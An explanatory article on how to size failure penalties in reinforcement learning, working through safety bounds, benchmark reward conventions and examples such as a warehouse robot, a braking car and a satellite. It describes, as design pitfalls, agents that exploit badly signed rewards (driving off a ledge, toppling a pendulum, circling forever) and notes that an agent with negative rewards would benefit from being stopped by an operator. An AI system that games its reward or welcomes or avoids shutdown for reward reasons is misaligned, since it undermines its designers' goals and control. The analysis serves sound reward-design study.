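# Failure penalties in reinforcement learning: how to design them and how large they must be

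## Reward, failure and the penalty term

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, calculated with a formula the designer wrote. A failure penalty is a fixed amount that the designer subtracts from the reward when the agent fails, such as when a car crashes, a robot falls over, or a software agent runs a command that destroys data.

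Failure penalties are common and take one line of code to add, but choosing their size is harder. *Define Observation and Reward Signals in Custom Environments*, a guide for users of MathWorks' engineering software, recommends a small positive reward for each successful step and "a large penalty when the agent fails". Under this advice, how large the penalty should be depends on the scale of the other reward terms. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) observes that practitioners mostly treat the penalty's size as a heuristic.

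### States, rewards and returns

The usual vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of step-by-step choice. Sutton and Barto describe it in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning. At each discrete time step, the agent is in some state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The state has to include everything about the past that affects the future. For a warehouse robot, that might mean position, speed and battery charge. Training changes the agent's policy, which is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in every state.

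What the agent maximises is the return, the sum of rewards from now on:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is at most 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by it. At γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps later counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100. At γ = 1, the return is the undiscounted sum of the rewards, which stays finite only if the rewards stop at some point.

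Many tasks come in episodes, such as one game or one delivery, and an episode ends when the agent reaches a terminal state. By convention, a terminal state leads only back to itself and gives a reward of 0 at every step, so the return from it is zero. Many of the problems with failure penalties stem from this convention.

The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. The best achievable value v(s) of a state s satisfies

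v(s) = max over actions of the expected value of [r + γ·v(s′)],

where s′ is the state that comes next. In words: an optimal policy picks the action for which the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state is highest. Sutton and Barto add that agents rarely learn an optimal policy in practice. A result about optimal policies therefore describes the behaviour that scores best under a reward function, and a trained agent may do something else.

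### The failure set, the penalty and three lookalikes

The failure set contains the states or events that the designer wants never to occur. Thresholds usually define its boundary. For example, *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), a method for training legged robots with fewer falls, counts a simulated Unitree Go1 robot dog as fallen when its body leaves a set range of heights or tilts more than 60 degrees. The failure penalty p is the amount that the designer subtracts from the reward r on entry to the failure set, so the reward is r − p at the moment of failure and r everywhere else. In Massiani and colleagues' formulation, the system enters a sink state after a failure and the run ends.

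Failure does not always end the task, though. Sutton and Barto describe a robot that collects empty cans for a reward of 1 each. If its battery runs flat, it gets a reward of −3 and someone has to rescue it, but it then carries on with a full charge. Because it can keep collecting cans, the −3 accounts for nearly all the reward it loses by failing.

A per-step penalty differs from a failure penalty. Designers often give a reward of −1 for every step spent in a maze, which applies to good and bad behaviour alike and adds up to a total that depends on the episode's length. The word "penalty" is used for both kinds. In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) train a 90-centimetre humanoid to climb and vault obstacles, using a reward with seven terms under the heading "penalties", for jerky motion, feet over an edge and the like. All seven accrue step by step, and none penalises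 falling over.

Shaping terms guide learning without being part of the goal. For example, one method that Daneshmand and colleagues compare with their own subtracts 1 from the reward on each step where a backup controller has taken over from the learner. The agent has not fallen at that point, but this term discourages it from entering the region where falls begin. Massiani and colleagues call the failure penalty itself a form of shaping, since it also alters the original reward. The distinction is still useful because the designer wants to prevent falls for their own sake, but discourages entering that region only to make falls less likely.

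Designers can also leave the unwanted event out of the reward and count it separately. A benchmark in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) uses both methods. Its simulated robots earn a bonus for each step they stay upright plus a reward for speed, and the episode ends if they fall. Moving faster than a threshold adds 1 to a separate tally, which must not exceed 25 per episode. The designer chooses this kind of limit and the algorithm works out how much weight the tally needs, instead of the designer setting the weight directly, as with a failure penalty.

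### A robot, a dock and a ledge

Suppose a warehouse robot receives a reward of −1 for every step, a common way to encourage speed. The dock is 20 steps away and a ledge is 2 steps away. The episode ends when the robot reaches the dock or goes over the ledge. There is no discounting or randomness.

Driving to the dock returns −20 and driving off the ledge returns −2, so the optimal policy is to drive off the ledge. A learning algorithm that works correctly can learn this policy.

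With a failure penalty of p, jumping returns −2 − p and working still returns −20, so working is better only when p is greater than 18. The threshold is 18 because jumping avoids 18 steps of work, each with a reward of −1. A penalty of 10 is ten times the size of the step penalty, but jumping still returns −12 and remains the better plan. At exactly 18 the two plans tie, and an optimal policy may follow either. Above 18, the optimal policy never jumps and so never incurs the penalty, which is why penalties of 19 and 19,000 give the same optimal behaviour and the same return.

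With a reward of r per step and a failure penalty of p, jumping returns 2r − p and docking returns 20r, so docking is better when p > −18r. No penalty is needed if r is positive, but if r is negative, the penalty must be greater than 18|r|.

| Reward per step | Return from jumping, no penalty | Return from docking | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | −20 | more than 18 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | any positive amount |
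| +1 | +2 | +20 | none |

With +1 per step, the designer could even give the robot a reward of 17 for jumping, and docking would still earn more. But docking also ends the episode, so a robot that drives in circles collects more reward than one that does its job. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) describes how an agent whose rewards are always positive avoids endings, including successful ones, while an agent whose rewards are always negative returns to endings it has already found, including failures. The paper warns that this bias may be fatal to a practical application if users don't know about it.

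### Ending the episode is already a penalty or a bonus

To generalise the ledge example, let v be the return the agent would have collected by carrying on. Failure replaces v with zero and subtracts the penalty p, so it lowers the return by p + v. Ending the episode is an implicit penalty on top of p if v is positive, but an implicit bonus that p has to outweigh if v is negative. After two steps on the way to the dock, the robot still has 18 step penalties ahead, so v = −18.

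*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues, 2019) shows the same effect in a simulated pendulum that has to be balanced upright. The controller multiplies the pendulum's angle by one adjustable number, θ, to set the motor's torque, and the cost at each step is the squared angle plus the squared torque. The best setting is near θ = −0.1. When the researchers ended each episode as soon as the pendulum leaned past 2 radians, a second, false optimum appeared at θ = 0.5. That controller pushes the pendulum over as fast as it can and so avoids all further costs. A penalty at termination removes the problem, as does an "alive bonus", a constant reward for every step before the end. The researchers suggest converting costs into positive rewards instead, which leaves no penalty to tune, though they found that this could slow optimisation. They also felt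 that earlier literature had not stressed the danger enough.

In a task that never ends, only the differences between rewards matter, not their signs, because adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state and does not change which actions are best. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function* mentions such an offset as a remedy that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But when the agent's actions determine when the episode ends, the offset can change the optimal policy. For example, adding 2 to each step's reward turns the robot's −1 into +1, and the optimal policy changes from jumping to driving around forever.

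The sign of the reward is especially easy to overlook when nobody writes the reward by hand. In imitation learning, an algorithm may infer a reward function from demonstrations, and whether the inferred rewards are positive or negative can depend on the method rather than the demonstrations. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes two that test for this. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out or enter a third state and finish early. Every reward is +1 in the first task and −1 in the second. A method that gives all states a negative reward does well on the second and badly on the first, regardless of what it has learned from the demonstrations. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022), which infers rewards from preferences, forces all learned rewards to be negative in an aircraft-landing task called Land, because ending early there generally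 means success.

The same reasoning applies when an operator can switch the agent off. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022), an outside observer can stop the agent on seeing undesirable behaviour, and the agent then stays in a sink state with a reward of 0 until the episode ends. This deters an agent whose remaining rewards would have been positive, but an agent that receives a negative reward at each step would benefit from being stopped.

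Whether the implicit penalty applies depends on how the software handles the end of an episode. Most learning algorithms estimate a return by adding the estimated value of the next state to the reward just received. At a true terminal state, the value to add is zero. At a time limit, the algorithm should still add the estimate, because the experimenter chose to stop there and the task could have continued. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, from the maintainers of the Gymnasium library of test tasks, reports that many programs confused the two, which makes them treat running out of time as a failure. In July 2022, only one of the top four search results for a tutorial on DQN, a standard algorithm, handled this correctly.

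Chen and colleagues deliberately treat failures differently from other episode endings. When their humanoid's torso touches something with a force above 1 newton, or its body accelerates too violently, the episode ends and the robot loses all future reward, which can be up to about 6.6 per step from the positive terms. When time runs out or the robot walks off its patch of terrain, the algorithm bootstraps, so the robot loses nothing. On stepping stones and balance beams, the threat of losing future reward tended to make policies halt in front of the obstacle to avoid falling, so the team added a bonus for keeping roughly to the commanded speed.

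### What benchmark tasks charge for a fall

Standard test tasks make these choices too, often in places where a reader will not look. An appendix to *SafeExplorer* lists the reward on the final step of a fall in its three simulated tasks:

| Task | Reward on the step that ends in a fall |
|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | includes an explicit −1 |
| Go1, a robot dog | 0 |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | a "healthy" bonus of 1, minus small costs for effort and contact |

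So the same kind of event brings a penalty in one task, nothing in another and a small reward in the third. The experimenters added the HalfCheetah entry themselves, since the standard version of that task never ends early. The Go1 code has an optional termination penalty, which they left at zero in the main runs.

Daneshmand and colleagues call the −1 penalty immaterial beside returns in the thousands, and a rough calculation supports them. Their method earns about 3,855 per episode on HalfCheetah, or 3.9 per step over 1,000 steps. At their discount factor of 0.99, discounted future rewards at that rate total about 390. An agent that falls loses that 390, and the explicit penalty takes away only 1 more. The same calculation for Ant gives about 270, compared with the bonus of 1. For a competent agent, then, nearly all the deterrent in these tasks comes from ending the episode. Early in training,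 the agent earns little per step, so it has less to lose and a penalty or bonus of 1 matters more.

The reward can also differ between versions of a task. In Farama Foundation's documentation for Ant, the reward is a healthy bonus (1 per step by default) plus forward progress, minus penalties for effort and contact. According to the foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, earlier releases gave the healthy bonus on every step, even when the robot was unhealthy. The current release gives it only when the robot is healthy, and agents learn faster as a result.

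Some researchers remove the bonus altogether. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) does this for Hopper, Ant and Humanoid, three simulated walking tasks, so that the task reward "does not implicitly encode the safety objective". This makes for a cleaner test of a safety method, but some implicit penalty remains. A fall still ends the episode, so a robot that was earning net positive reward by moving forward loses what it would have earned in the rest of the run. Two papers that report falls on "Ant" may therefore penalize a fall by quite different amounts, even if neither mentions a failure penalty.

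Setting p deliberately means answering three questions. First, how large must p be, given the rest of the reward, for every optimal policy to avoid failure wherever it can? Massiani and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, a finite penalty is enough. Second, when failures can happen by chance, what failure rate does a given p imply is acceptable? Third, how does the size of p affect an agent during learning, while its policy is still far from optimal?

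## The smallest penalty that makes failure a bad choice

Comparing two plans was enough to find the warehouse robot's threshold of 18, but most tasks have too many plans to compare one by one. The general method is to compare the most rewarding way to fail with the least rewarding way to stay safe. If failing still earns less, no optimal policy chooses it. The simplest case is a task without randomness, where each action has only one possible result.

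### A car that can no longer stop

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a person standing in the road. The driver can't steer, and full braking slows the car by 8 metres per second every second, so the car needs 2.5 seconds and 25 metres to stop. If the person is 30 metres ahead, the driver can still avoid a collision. If the person is 20 metres ahead, the car has not hit anyone yet, but a collision is certain.

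*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, by Thomas, Luo and Ma, uses a similar car to introduce "irrecoverable states". Every sequence of actions from such a state ends in failure, though the state itself is not a failure. Roboticists also use the term "inevitable collision states". *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) applies it to an aircraft's state when every path the aircraft could fly from there eventually passes through a forbidden state.

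Massiani and colleagues take their vocabulary from viability theory, a branch of mathematics about systems that have to stay within limits. A state is viable if some policy can avoid failure from it forever. The viable states form the viability kernel, the largest region in which an agent can remain safe. Designers can usually write down the failure set but not the kernel, because the kernel depends on how the system moves. For the car, they would need to know the speed, the distance and the strength of the brakes.

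The time to failure is the longest the agent can delay failure once it has left the viable states. If the person is 20 metres ahead, the car hits them after 1 second at constant speed, or after about 1.4 seconds with full braking. If the person is just under 25 metres ahead, the car hits them after almost 2.5 seconds with full braking. If 20 metres per second is the car's top speed, the time to failure never exceeds 2.5 seconds, or 25 steps for an agent that acts ten times a second.

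This delay raises the required penalty because the agent can collect reward between its fatal mistake and the failure, and because discounting shrinks a penalty that comes later.

### The best way to fail and the worst way to stay safe

Thomas and colleagues prove a bound on the penalty that requires very little knowledge of the task. They assume that every reward lies between r_min and r_max, that the discount factor γ is below 1, and that an agent that fails stays in the failed state forever and receives −C on every step. A fatal action is one that takes the agent out of the viability kernel, and H is the largest number of steps that can pass between a fatal action and the resulting failure.

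The proof starts with an agent that takes a fatal action. At best, it receives r_max on each of the next H steps and then −C on every step after that. Failing sooner would only replace some of the r_max rewards with −C. Its return is therefore at most

r_max(1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ) − Cγ^H/(1 − γ).

Now suppose the agent takes an action that keeps it in the kernel. It can then avoid failure forever. Even if it receives the lowest possible reward on every step, its return is at least

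r_min/(1 − γ).

Failure is the worse choice whenever the first quantity is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ gives

r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H < r_min,

and solving for C gives the bound:

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

If the penalty is above this value, every action that keeps the agent viable is worth more than every fatal action, so an optimal policy that starts in a viable state never fails. The designer needs to know only γ, the range of the rewards and a limit on the time to failure, and doesn't need to know which states are viable.

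Thomas and colleagues count H from the first irrecoverable state in their formal assumption, but from the fatal action, one step earlier, in their proof. A designer who measures H from the irrecoverable state should add 1 before using the formula.

### One payment or a charge on every step

The agent pays C on every step forever, whereas it pays the failure penalty p once. At the first step in the failed state, the endless series of charges is worth

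C + γC + γ²C + … = C/(1 − γ),

so a single penalty of C/(1 − γ) has the same effect. Confusing the two is an easy and expensive mistake, because most software ends the episode at failure. A designer who calculates C and subtracts it once has charged only a fraction 1 − γ of the required amount. At γ = 0.99, that is one hundredth.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and H = 10, the bound gives these values:

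| Discount factor γ | C, charged on every step | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.87 | 18.7 |
| 0.6 | 164 | 411 |

At γ = 0.99, ten steps of full reward are worth 9.6, and a penalty ten steps away is discounted to 90 per cent of its size, so a penalty of 10.6 cancels the rewards. At γ = 0.6, the same rewards are worth only 2.5, but the penalty is discounted to 0.6 per cent of its size, so it must be 411 to cancel them. As γ approaches 1, the required penalty approaches 10, the total reward the agent could collect before failing.

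The extra step in H, from 10 to 11, raises the single penalty only slightly for a far-sighted agent (from 10.6 to 11.7 at γ = 0.99) but by much more for a short-sighted one (from 411 to 687 at γ = 0.6). Discount factors that low are rare in robotics, though Massiani and colleagues use 0.6 in their simulated satellite tasks.

### A learning algorithm built on the bound

An agent can compare actions exactly only if it knows how each one affects the world. Thomas and colleagues therefore extend the proof to an agent that learns a predictive model. For each action, the model predicts a set of possible next states. They call the model calibrated if this set always contains the true next state. The agent values each action as if the worst state in the set will occur, so with a calibrated model its estimates never exceed the true values.

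When C is above the bound, the true value of a fatal action is less than r_min/(1 − γ), and its cautious estimate is no higher than its true value. Any action whose cautious estimate reaches r_min/(1 − γ) is therefore safe. If at least one such action exists, an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate picks a safe one. In unfamiliar states, the model has to output a large set to be sure of including the truth, which lowers the estimates. They may fall so far that no action reaches r_min/(1 − γ), and the guarantee then no longer applies.

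The practical algorithm is called Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization, or SMBPO. After each real episode, it updates several neural networks that predict the next state, looks up the lowest and highest rewards so far, and recalculates C from the formula. It then simulates runs of H steps from states the agent has actually visited, and trains the policy on batches of 10 per cent real and 90 per cent simulated experience. Any failed state gets a fixed value of −C/(1 − γ), which is the one-time form of the penalty.

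H is a guess because nobody knows these robots' true time to failure. The researchers tried 5 and 10, found that 10 worked slightly better, and used it in every experiment with γ = 0.99. A larger H is more likely to cover the true value, but prediction errors build up over longer simulated runs. The algorithm also departs from the theory by averaging the networks' predictions instead of taking the worst. The researchers found that the average worked better, probably because the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore.

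They tested SMBPO on four simulated robots: Hopper, Ant, Humanoid and a version of HalfCheetah that fails when its head touches the ground. The reward was for moving forward, with a small deduction for effort. They trained each method five times per task and mainly compared its return with its total number of failures during training. SMBPO matched or beat four methods that learn without a predictive model, with "a fraction of the violations".

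Part of that advantage may come from the predictive model, since an agent that practises in simulation needs less real experience and so has fewer chances to fail. The comparison with MBPO, the same algorithm with C = 0, tests the penalty more directly. MBPO learned at a competitive speed but failed more often. When the researchers set C by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer failures and slower gains in reward. So the penalty reduced failures, although the experiments do not test the guarantee, which concerns optimal policies.

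### Safe value functions

Thomas and colleagues derive their bound by assuming that a safe agent might receive the worst possible reward forever. Massiani and colleagues instead use the return a safe agent can actually achieve, which gives a more precise threshold.

Let V be the best return from a viable state for an agent that never fails, and V_p the best return for an agent that may fail but receives a penalty of p if it does. The central condition is that the highest V_p among unviable states must be lower than the lowest V among viable states. For tasks that proceed in steps, each side also includes the reward for the step that leads to that state.

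This is enough because no policy that starts in a viable state and eventually fails can be optimal. A second policy can copy the failing policy until the moment it would leave the viability kernel and act safely from then on. The two collect the same rewards up to that moment. Afterwards, the second policy is in a viable state and the failing policy is in an unviable one, which the condition makes worth less, so the second policy has the higher return.

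A large enough penalty always produces this gap. An agent in an unviable state can postpone the penalty by at most T_f steps, where T_f is the limit on the time to failure. If R is the highest reward available in unviable states, the agent's return there is at most

R(1 − γ^(T_f+1))/(1 − γ) − pγ^(T_f).

Raising p pushes this quantity down without limit, while the best return from safe behaviour does not depend on p at all. At some finite penalty, the values on the two sides therefore separate. Massiani and colleagues give the threshold as

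p* = [R(1 − γ^(T_f+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_low] / γ^(T_f).

Here V_low is the lowest V in the kernel, R_out is the highest reward for any action that leads outside the kernel, and R_in is the lowest reward for any action that leads to a state inside it.

When R and R_out are set to r_max, R_in to r_min, V_low to r_min/(1 − γ) and H to T_f + 1, this formula equals the single-payment bound of Thomas and colleagues plus r_max. The two results differ by r_max only because Massiani and colleagues let the agent collect an ordinary reward on the step when it fails.

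When p is above p*, every optimal policy avoids failure from every viable state and does at least as well there as any other policy that never fails. Massiani and colleagues call the resulting value function a safe value function. As at the warehouse ledge, an optimal agent that starts in a viable state never incurs the penalty, so increasing p further lowers only the values of unviable states.

In continuous time, a cut-off value inside the gap separates viable from unviable states, so the value function also shows which states are in the kernel. An engineer could use it to find where the car can still stop, without calculating braking distances.

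The theorem also holds if the run continues after a failure, as with the can-collecting robot. The penalty then has to outweigh whatever the agent can earn afterwards, which is finite because of discounting.

### A robot on a shelf

Massiani and colleagues illustrate the threshold with a robot that drives along a shelf. Time is continuous, so rewards accrue per second, and a reward t seconds away counts for e^(−t/τ) of its full size. The constant τ measures how far-sighted the robot is: a reward τ seconds away counts for 37 per cent. The threshold becomes

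p* = (Rτ − V_low)·e^(T_f/τ) − Rτ.

The shelf has length L = 1 and the robot moves at v = 0.2, so driving from one end to the other takes 5 seconds. The robot receives −1 per second on the shelf until it reaches the far end, where it can stay for a reward of 0. If it drives off the near edge, it receives +1 per second while it falls, then hits the ground and breaks. This reward is deliberately bad because it makes falling attractive.

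For a robot at the near edge with τ = 1, driving to the far end is worth −0.99. A fall of 1 second is worth +0.63 before the penalty, so falling is better by 1.63. The penalty arrives a second later and counts for 37 per cent of its size, so it must exceed 1.63/0.37, or about 4.4, to make falling the worse choice.

| Fall time in seconds | Advantage of falling, before the penalty | Share of the penalty that counts at the edge | Threshold p* |
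|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.63 | 37% | 4.4 |
| 3 | 1.94 | 5.0% | 39 |
| 5 | 1.99 | 0.67% | 295 |

From the top row to the bottom row, the required penalty grows 67-fold, while the advantage of falling grows by about a fifth. Almost all of the increase in the required penalty comes from discounting. Each extra second of falling multiplies the required penalty by roughly e, or 2.7. In a task with discrete steps, each extra step of delay divides it by roughly γ.

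The threshold is exact here because all the worst cases in the formula occur together. With any smaller penalty, the robot falls from at least some positions. The edge is the least valuable place on the shelf, the falling robot earns the maximum reward all the way down, and every fall from the edge takes the full time.

Making the robot more far-sighted lowers p* only up to a point. With a fall time of 1 second, p* is about 59 at τ = 0.2 and 4.4 at τ = 1, but it rises again towards 6 as τ grows very large. A very far-sighted robot barely discounts either the penalty or the 5 seconds of negative reward for crossing the shelf, and falling avoids that negative reward while earning 1 more.

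### Penalising the first sign of failure

In the shelf example, a smaller penalty is enough if the robot receives it when it crosses the edge instead of when it hits the ground, because discounting then no longer shrinks it. The penalty only has to exceed the advantage of falling, so the minimum penalties drop from 4.4, 39 and 295 to 1.63, 1.94 and 1.99. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the earlier state when one unviable state leads to another. They present this as a new argument for the engineering maxim "fail fast".

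For the car, this would mean penalising the moment when the distance to the person drops below the stopping distance, rather than the collision. But the designer has to know where that boundary lies. If the stopping distance is 25 metres and the penalty starts at 40, it also applies to viable states, and the best policy may become one that drives more slowly than safety requires. A designer who is unsure can set the boundary well inside the unviable region, for instance at 10 metres. The penalty then still comes before the collision, but only when the car can no longer avoid it.

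*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this. Any signal can serve as the penalty signal if its expected total is zero for policies that never fail and positive for policies that might. A signal applied only in the failure set always qualifies, but the penalty then has to grow exponentially with the length of the longest path from the edge of the kernel to failure. Signals that begin before failure can reduce this growth.

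### What the guarantee assumes

The smallest sufficient penalty is finite only if rewards are bounded. If the agent could earn arbitrarily large rewards before failing, no fixed penalty would always outweigh them.

The time to failure must also have a limit, and in a deterministic task with finitely many states it always does. If an agent could return to an unviable state, it could repeat the loop forever and never fail, which would make the state viable. So the agent can visit each unviable state at most once before it fails.

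This assumption often fails in continuous models of movement. When the equations of motion vary smoothly, a state just outside the kernel behaves almost like one just inside it, and failure can take arbitrarily long. The formula then gives no finite penalty. In one standard model of two-legged walking, for example, there are states from which a fall is unavoidable but takes infinitely many steps.

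Massiani and colleagues argue that such predictions are a flaw in the models near the boundary and do not describe real robots. In numerical studies of the same kind of walking model, a walker that can avoid falling can come to a stop within two steps. They also cite a model of landing honeybees in which a bee slows so gradually that it never touches down. Real bees land because their outstretched legs touch the surface while their bodies are still slightly above it.

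The proofs also require a deterministic environment. If chance can cause failure from every state, the viability kernel is empty, and the question becomes how much risk of failure is worth taking under a given penalty.

Finally, the guarantee applies to an exactly optimal policy. Neural networks only approximate the value function, and training a network to lower its estimate for an unviable state can also change its estimates for nearby viable states. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is still enough in that case.

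Some popular algorithms do not aim for the policy with the highest return. Soft actor-critic, on which SMBPO is based, adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied the agent's choices are. A setting called the temperature determines the size of the bonus. The best policy under this objective gives every action some probability, and Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues show that no finite penalty can reduce the probability of a fatal action to zero.

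They prove two weaker results instead. First, a large enough penalty pushes the probability of each fatal action below any level the designer chooses. Second, above some finite penalty, the most likely action in every viable state is safe, so an agent that always takes its most likely action after training never fails. However, raising the temperature counteracts the penalty. In their small grid world with a cliff, a high enough temperature overcame any fixed penalty.

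Their experiments also show a weakness of threshold penalties, which make failure a bad choice but give the agent no reason to stay well away from it. The researchers trained a simulated pendulum to lean towards 40 degrees, an angle its motor was too weak to hold, with a penalty of 90 for tipping past 90 degrees. Without disturbances, agents trained at temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5 both avoided failure in every test. When the researchers added random disturbances of up to half the motor's maximum command, the low-temperature agents leaned closer to the limit and avoided failure in only 16 per cent of episodes. The high-temperature agents stood more upright and avoided failure in 100 per cent of episodes, but earned less reward.

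### Why a much smaller penalty may be enough

All of these formulas give sufficient penalties, but most tasks, unlike the shelf, need a smaller penalty than the formula gives. A designer who knows less about a task needs a formula that covers more cases, including combinations of rewards and delays that never occur.

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a bound for undiscounted tasks that end at either a goal or an unsafe state. When nothing is random, the reward for entering the unsafe state should be lower than −(r_max − r_min)·D, where D is the longest time that any policy takes to finish the task. In the paper's example, a chain of four states, the goal is two steps away, the unsafe state is one step away and each step gives −1. The reward for the unsafe state has to be below −2, which matches the formula.

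In a larger space, the formula can give a far harsher penalty than necessary. Suppose the warehouse is a grid of 20 by 20 squares, still with −1 per step. The dock is never more than 38 steps away, so a reward of −39 for going over the ledge is enough from any square. But D is the length of the longest route, and a policy could pass through nearly all 400 squares before docking. The formula therefore gives a reward of about −400, roughly ten times the penalty needed.

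The bound of Thomas and colleagues can give a positive penalty even when none is necessary. For a walking robot with rewards between −1 and 5, a discount factor of 0.99 and H = 10, it gives a single penalty of about 163. If the robot earns 3 per step in its normal stride and needs at most 20 steps at −1 to recover from even its most precarious viable state, then staying upright is worth at least 227 from any viable state. Falling earns at most 48, so it is the worse choice even without a penalty.

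The excess comes mainly from r_min. The bound covers the case where a robot stays upright but earns −1 forever, although this robot can do much better. In SMBPO, r_min is the lowest reward seen so far, so a single unusual reward of −10 would raise the penalty from 163 to about 1,159, and a penalty that large can slow learning.

The threshold from Massiani and colleagues avoids this problem by using V_low, the best safe return from the worst viable state. For the walking robot, p* is negative, which is correct because no penalty is needed. But designers rarely know V_low in advance, because finding it requires solving the task safely from every viable state, which is what the penalty was meant to achieve.

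## How the rest of the reward changes the penalty required

A penalty is large or small only relative to the other rewards. Multiplying all rewards, including the penalty, by 10 multiplies every policy's return by 10, so the same policies remain optimal. Multiplying only the other rewards by 10 raises the threshold penalty tenfold, because every term in its formula is a reward or a sum of rewards.

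*Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) describes a small two-legged robot that learns to walk through mazes. The robot loses 0.5 when it touches a wall, receives 50 times its progress along the route, and gets 100 for reaching the goal. Hitting a wall cancels out 0.01 of progress, and reaching the goal offsets the penalty for 200 collisions. If the weight on progress were halved to 25, the same 0.5 penalty would cancel out 0.02 of progress, twice as much as before.

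Designers more often add a term that applies only in some states, such as a bonus for being near a target or a negative reward for using the motors. Its effect on the required penalty depends on whether those states are viable.

### A satellite with four different rewards

Massiani and colleagues work through this with a simplified satellite that moves only up and down. It fails if its height drops to 1, where it crashes, or reaches 15, where it loses radio contact. Gravity is the stronger force at low heights and the outward pull of the orbit at high ones. The target is height 10, where the two balance and a satellite at rest stays put with its thruster off. In each second, the thruster can change the satellite's speed by at most 1 unit per second.

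Viability depends on speed as well as height. A satellite at height 10 that is climbing at 5 units per second needs more than 12 units of height to stop, but the limit is only 5 units away, so it is unviable. A satellite at rest below a height of about 3.1 is also unviable, because full thrust can't hold it up.

The researchers divided the heights and speeds into a fine grid and calculated the optimal values numerically, with a discount factor of 0.6 and steps of one second. The required penalty varied greatly with the reward:

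| Reward on each step | Penalty required |
|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | any positive amount |
| 1 at rest at height 10, otherwise 0 | none |
| 1 within 1 unit of height 10, at any speed | 111 |
| −1 at speeds of 2 or more, and −u² for a thrust of u | 136 |

These differences follow from the threshold condition, which requires every unviable state to be worth less than every viable one. A reward term can therefore raise the required penalty either by making an unviable state more valuable or by making a viable state less valuable.

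### Why a reward for success needs only a token penalty

Suppose the satellite receives a reward of 1 for each step at rest at height 10 and nothing otherwise. The target is viable, and any state that can lead to a viable state is itself viable, so an unviable satellite can never reach the target and earns a return of 0 without a penalty. A viable satellite can always reach the target in this model and earn a return above 0, so the optimal policy avoids failure without a penalty.

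The margin can be very thin, though. If the target is 15 steps away, reaching it and staying there forever is worth only about 0.001 at this discount factor. A penalty of 1 widens the margin a little by lowering the value of the best unviable state to about −0.005.

In other tasks, success may be impossible from some viable states. If a closed door blocks the warehouse robot's dock and only docking earns a reward, waiting safely and driving off the ledge both return 0. An optimal policy may do either, but any positive penalty makes waiting the better choice. Any positive penalty is also enough when the rest of the reward is 0 everywhere. Every unviable state then has a negative value and every viable state has a value of 0, so an engineer can map the viable states without specifying a task.

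Designers rarely use such bare rewards. As Massiani and colleagues note, these rewards give an agent too little feedback to learn easily, and success can be hard to define mathematically. The terms that designers add to help learning make the size of the penalty critical.

### Rewards that never raise the threshold

Massiani and colleagues call a reward term benign if it adds positive rewards only in viable states, or negative rewards only in unviable ones. Such a term can only raise the value of staying safe or lower the value of failing, so it never raises the required penalty and may lower it. If a reward consists only of benign terms, any positive penalty is enough.

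This holds when the reward depends only on the state. The agent then receives the same reward in its last viable state whether its next move is safe or fatal, so that reward cancels out of the comparison. A bonus for the fatal move doesn't cancel, so it can increase the penalty required even though the move starts in a viable state.

A designer can use benign terms without knowing the exact boundary of the viability kernel. For the car that needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, a bonus that applies only when the road is clear for 60 metres is benign, and so is a deduction that applies only when the person is less than 10 metres away. But benign terms can change how the agent does its task. If the bonus for a clear road is large enough, the car might never approach its destination.

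### Rewards that an unviable satellite can also earn

The third reward in the table gives the satellite 1 for every step it spends between heights 9 and 11. A designer might choose it when they know where the satellite should be but not how fast it should be moving. This reward is easier to learn from, but it also goes to a satellite that is passing through the band too fast to stop. That satellite earns at least 1 before it fails, while a viable satellite far from the band may earn nothing for many steps. With a penalty of 1, some unviable states were still worth more than some viable ones, and the penalty had to be 111 to correct this everywhere.

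As in the shelf example, most of that figure comes from discounting. At γ = 0.6, a penalty nine steps away must be about 99 to cancel a reward of 1 received now. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1.1 would be enough. The satellite figures therefore don't show how large a penalty more far-sighted agents need, but the direction of each effect is the same for them.

### Costs that a viable satellite has to pay

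The fourth reward discourages high speed and heavy use of the thruster. A viable satellite that is heading quickly towards a limit must lose reward for both to avoid failure, up to 2 per step. An unviable satellite that is moving slowly can leave its thruster off and lose no reward for a while. Without a failure penalty, letting the satellite fail can therefore give a higher return than saving it.

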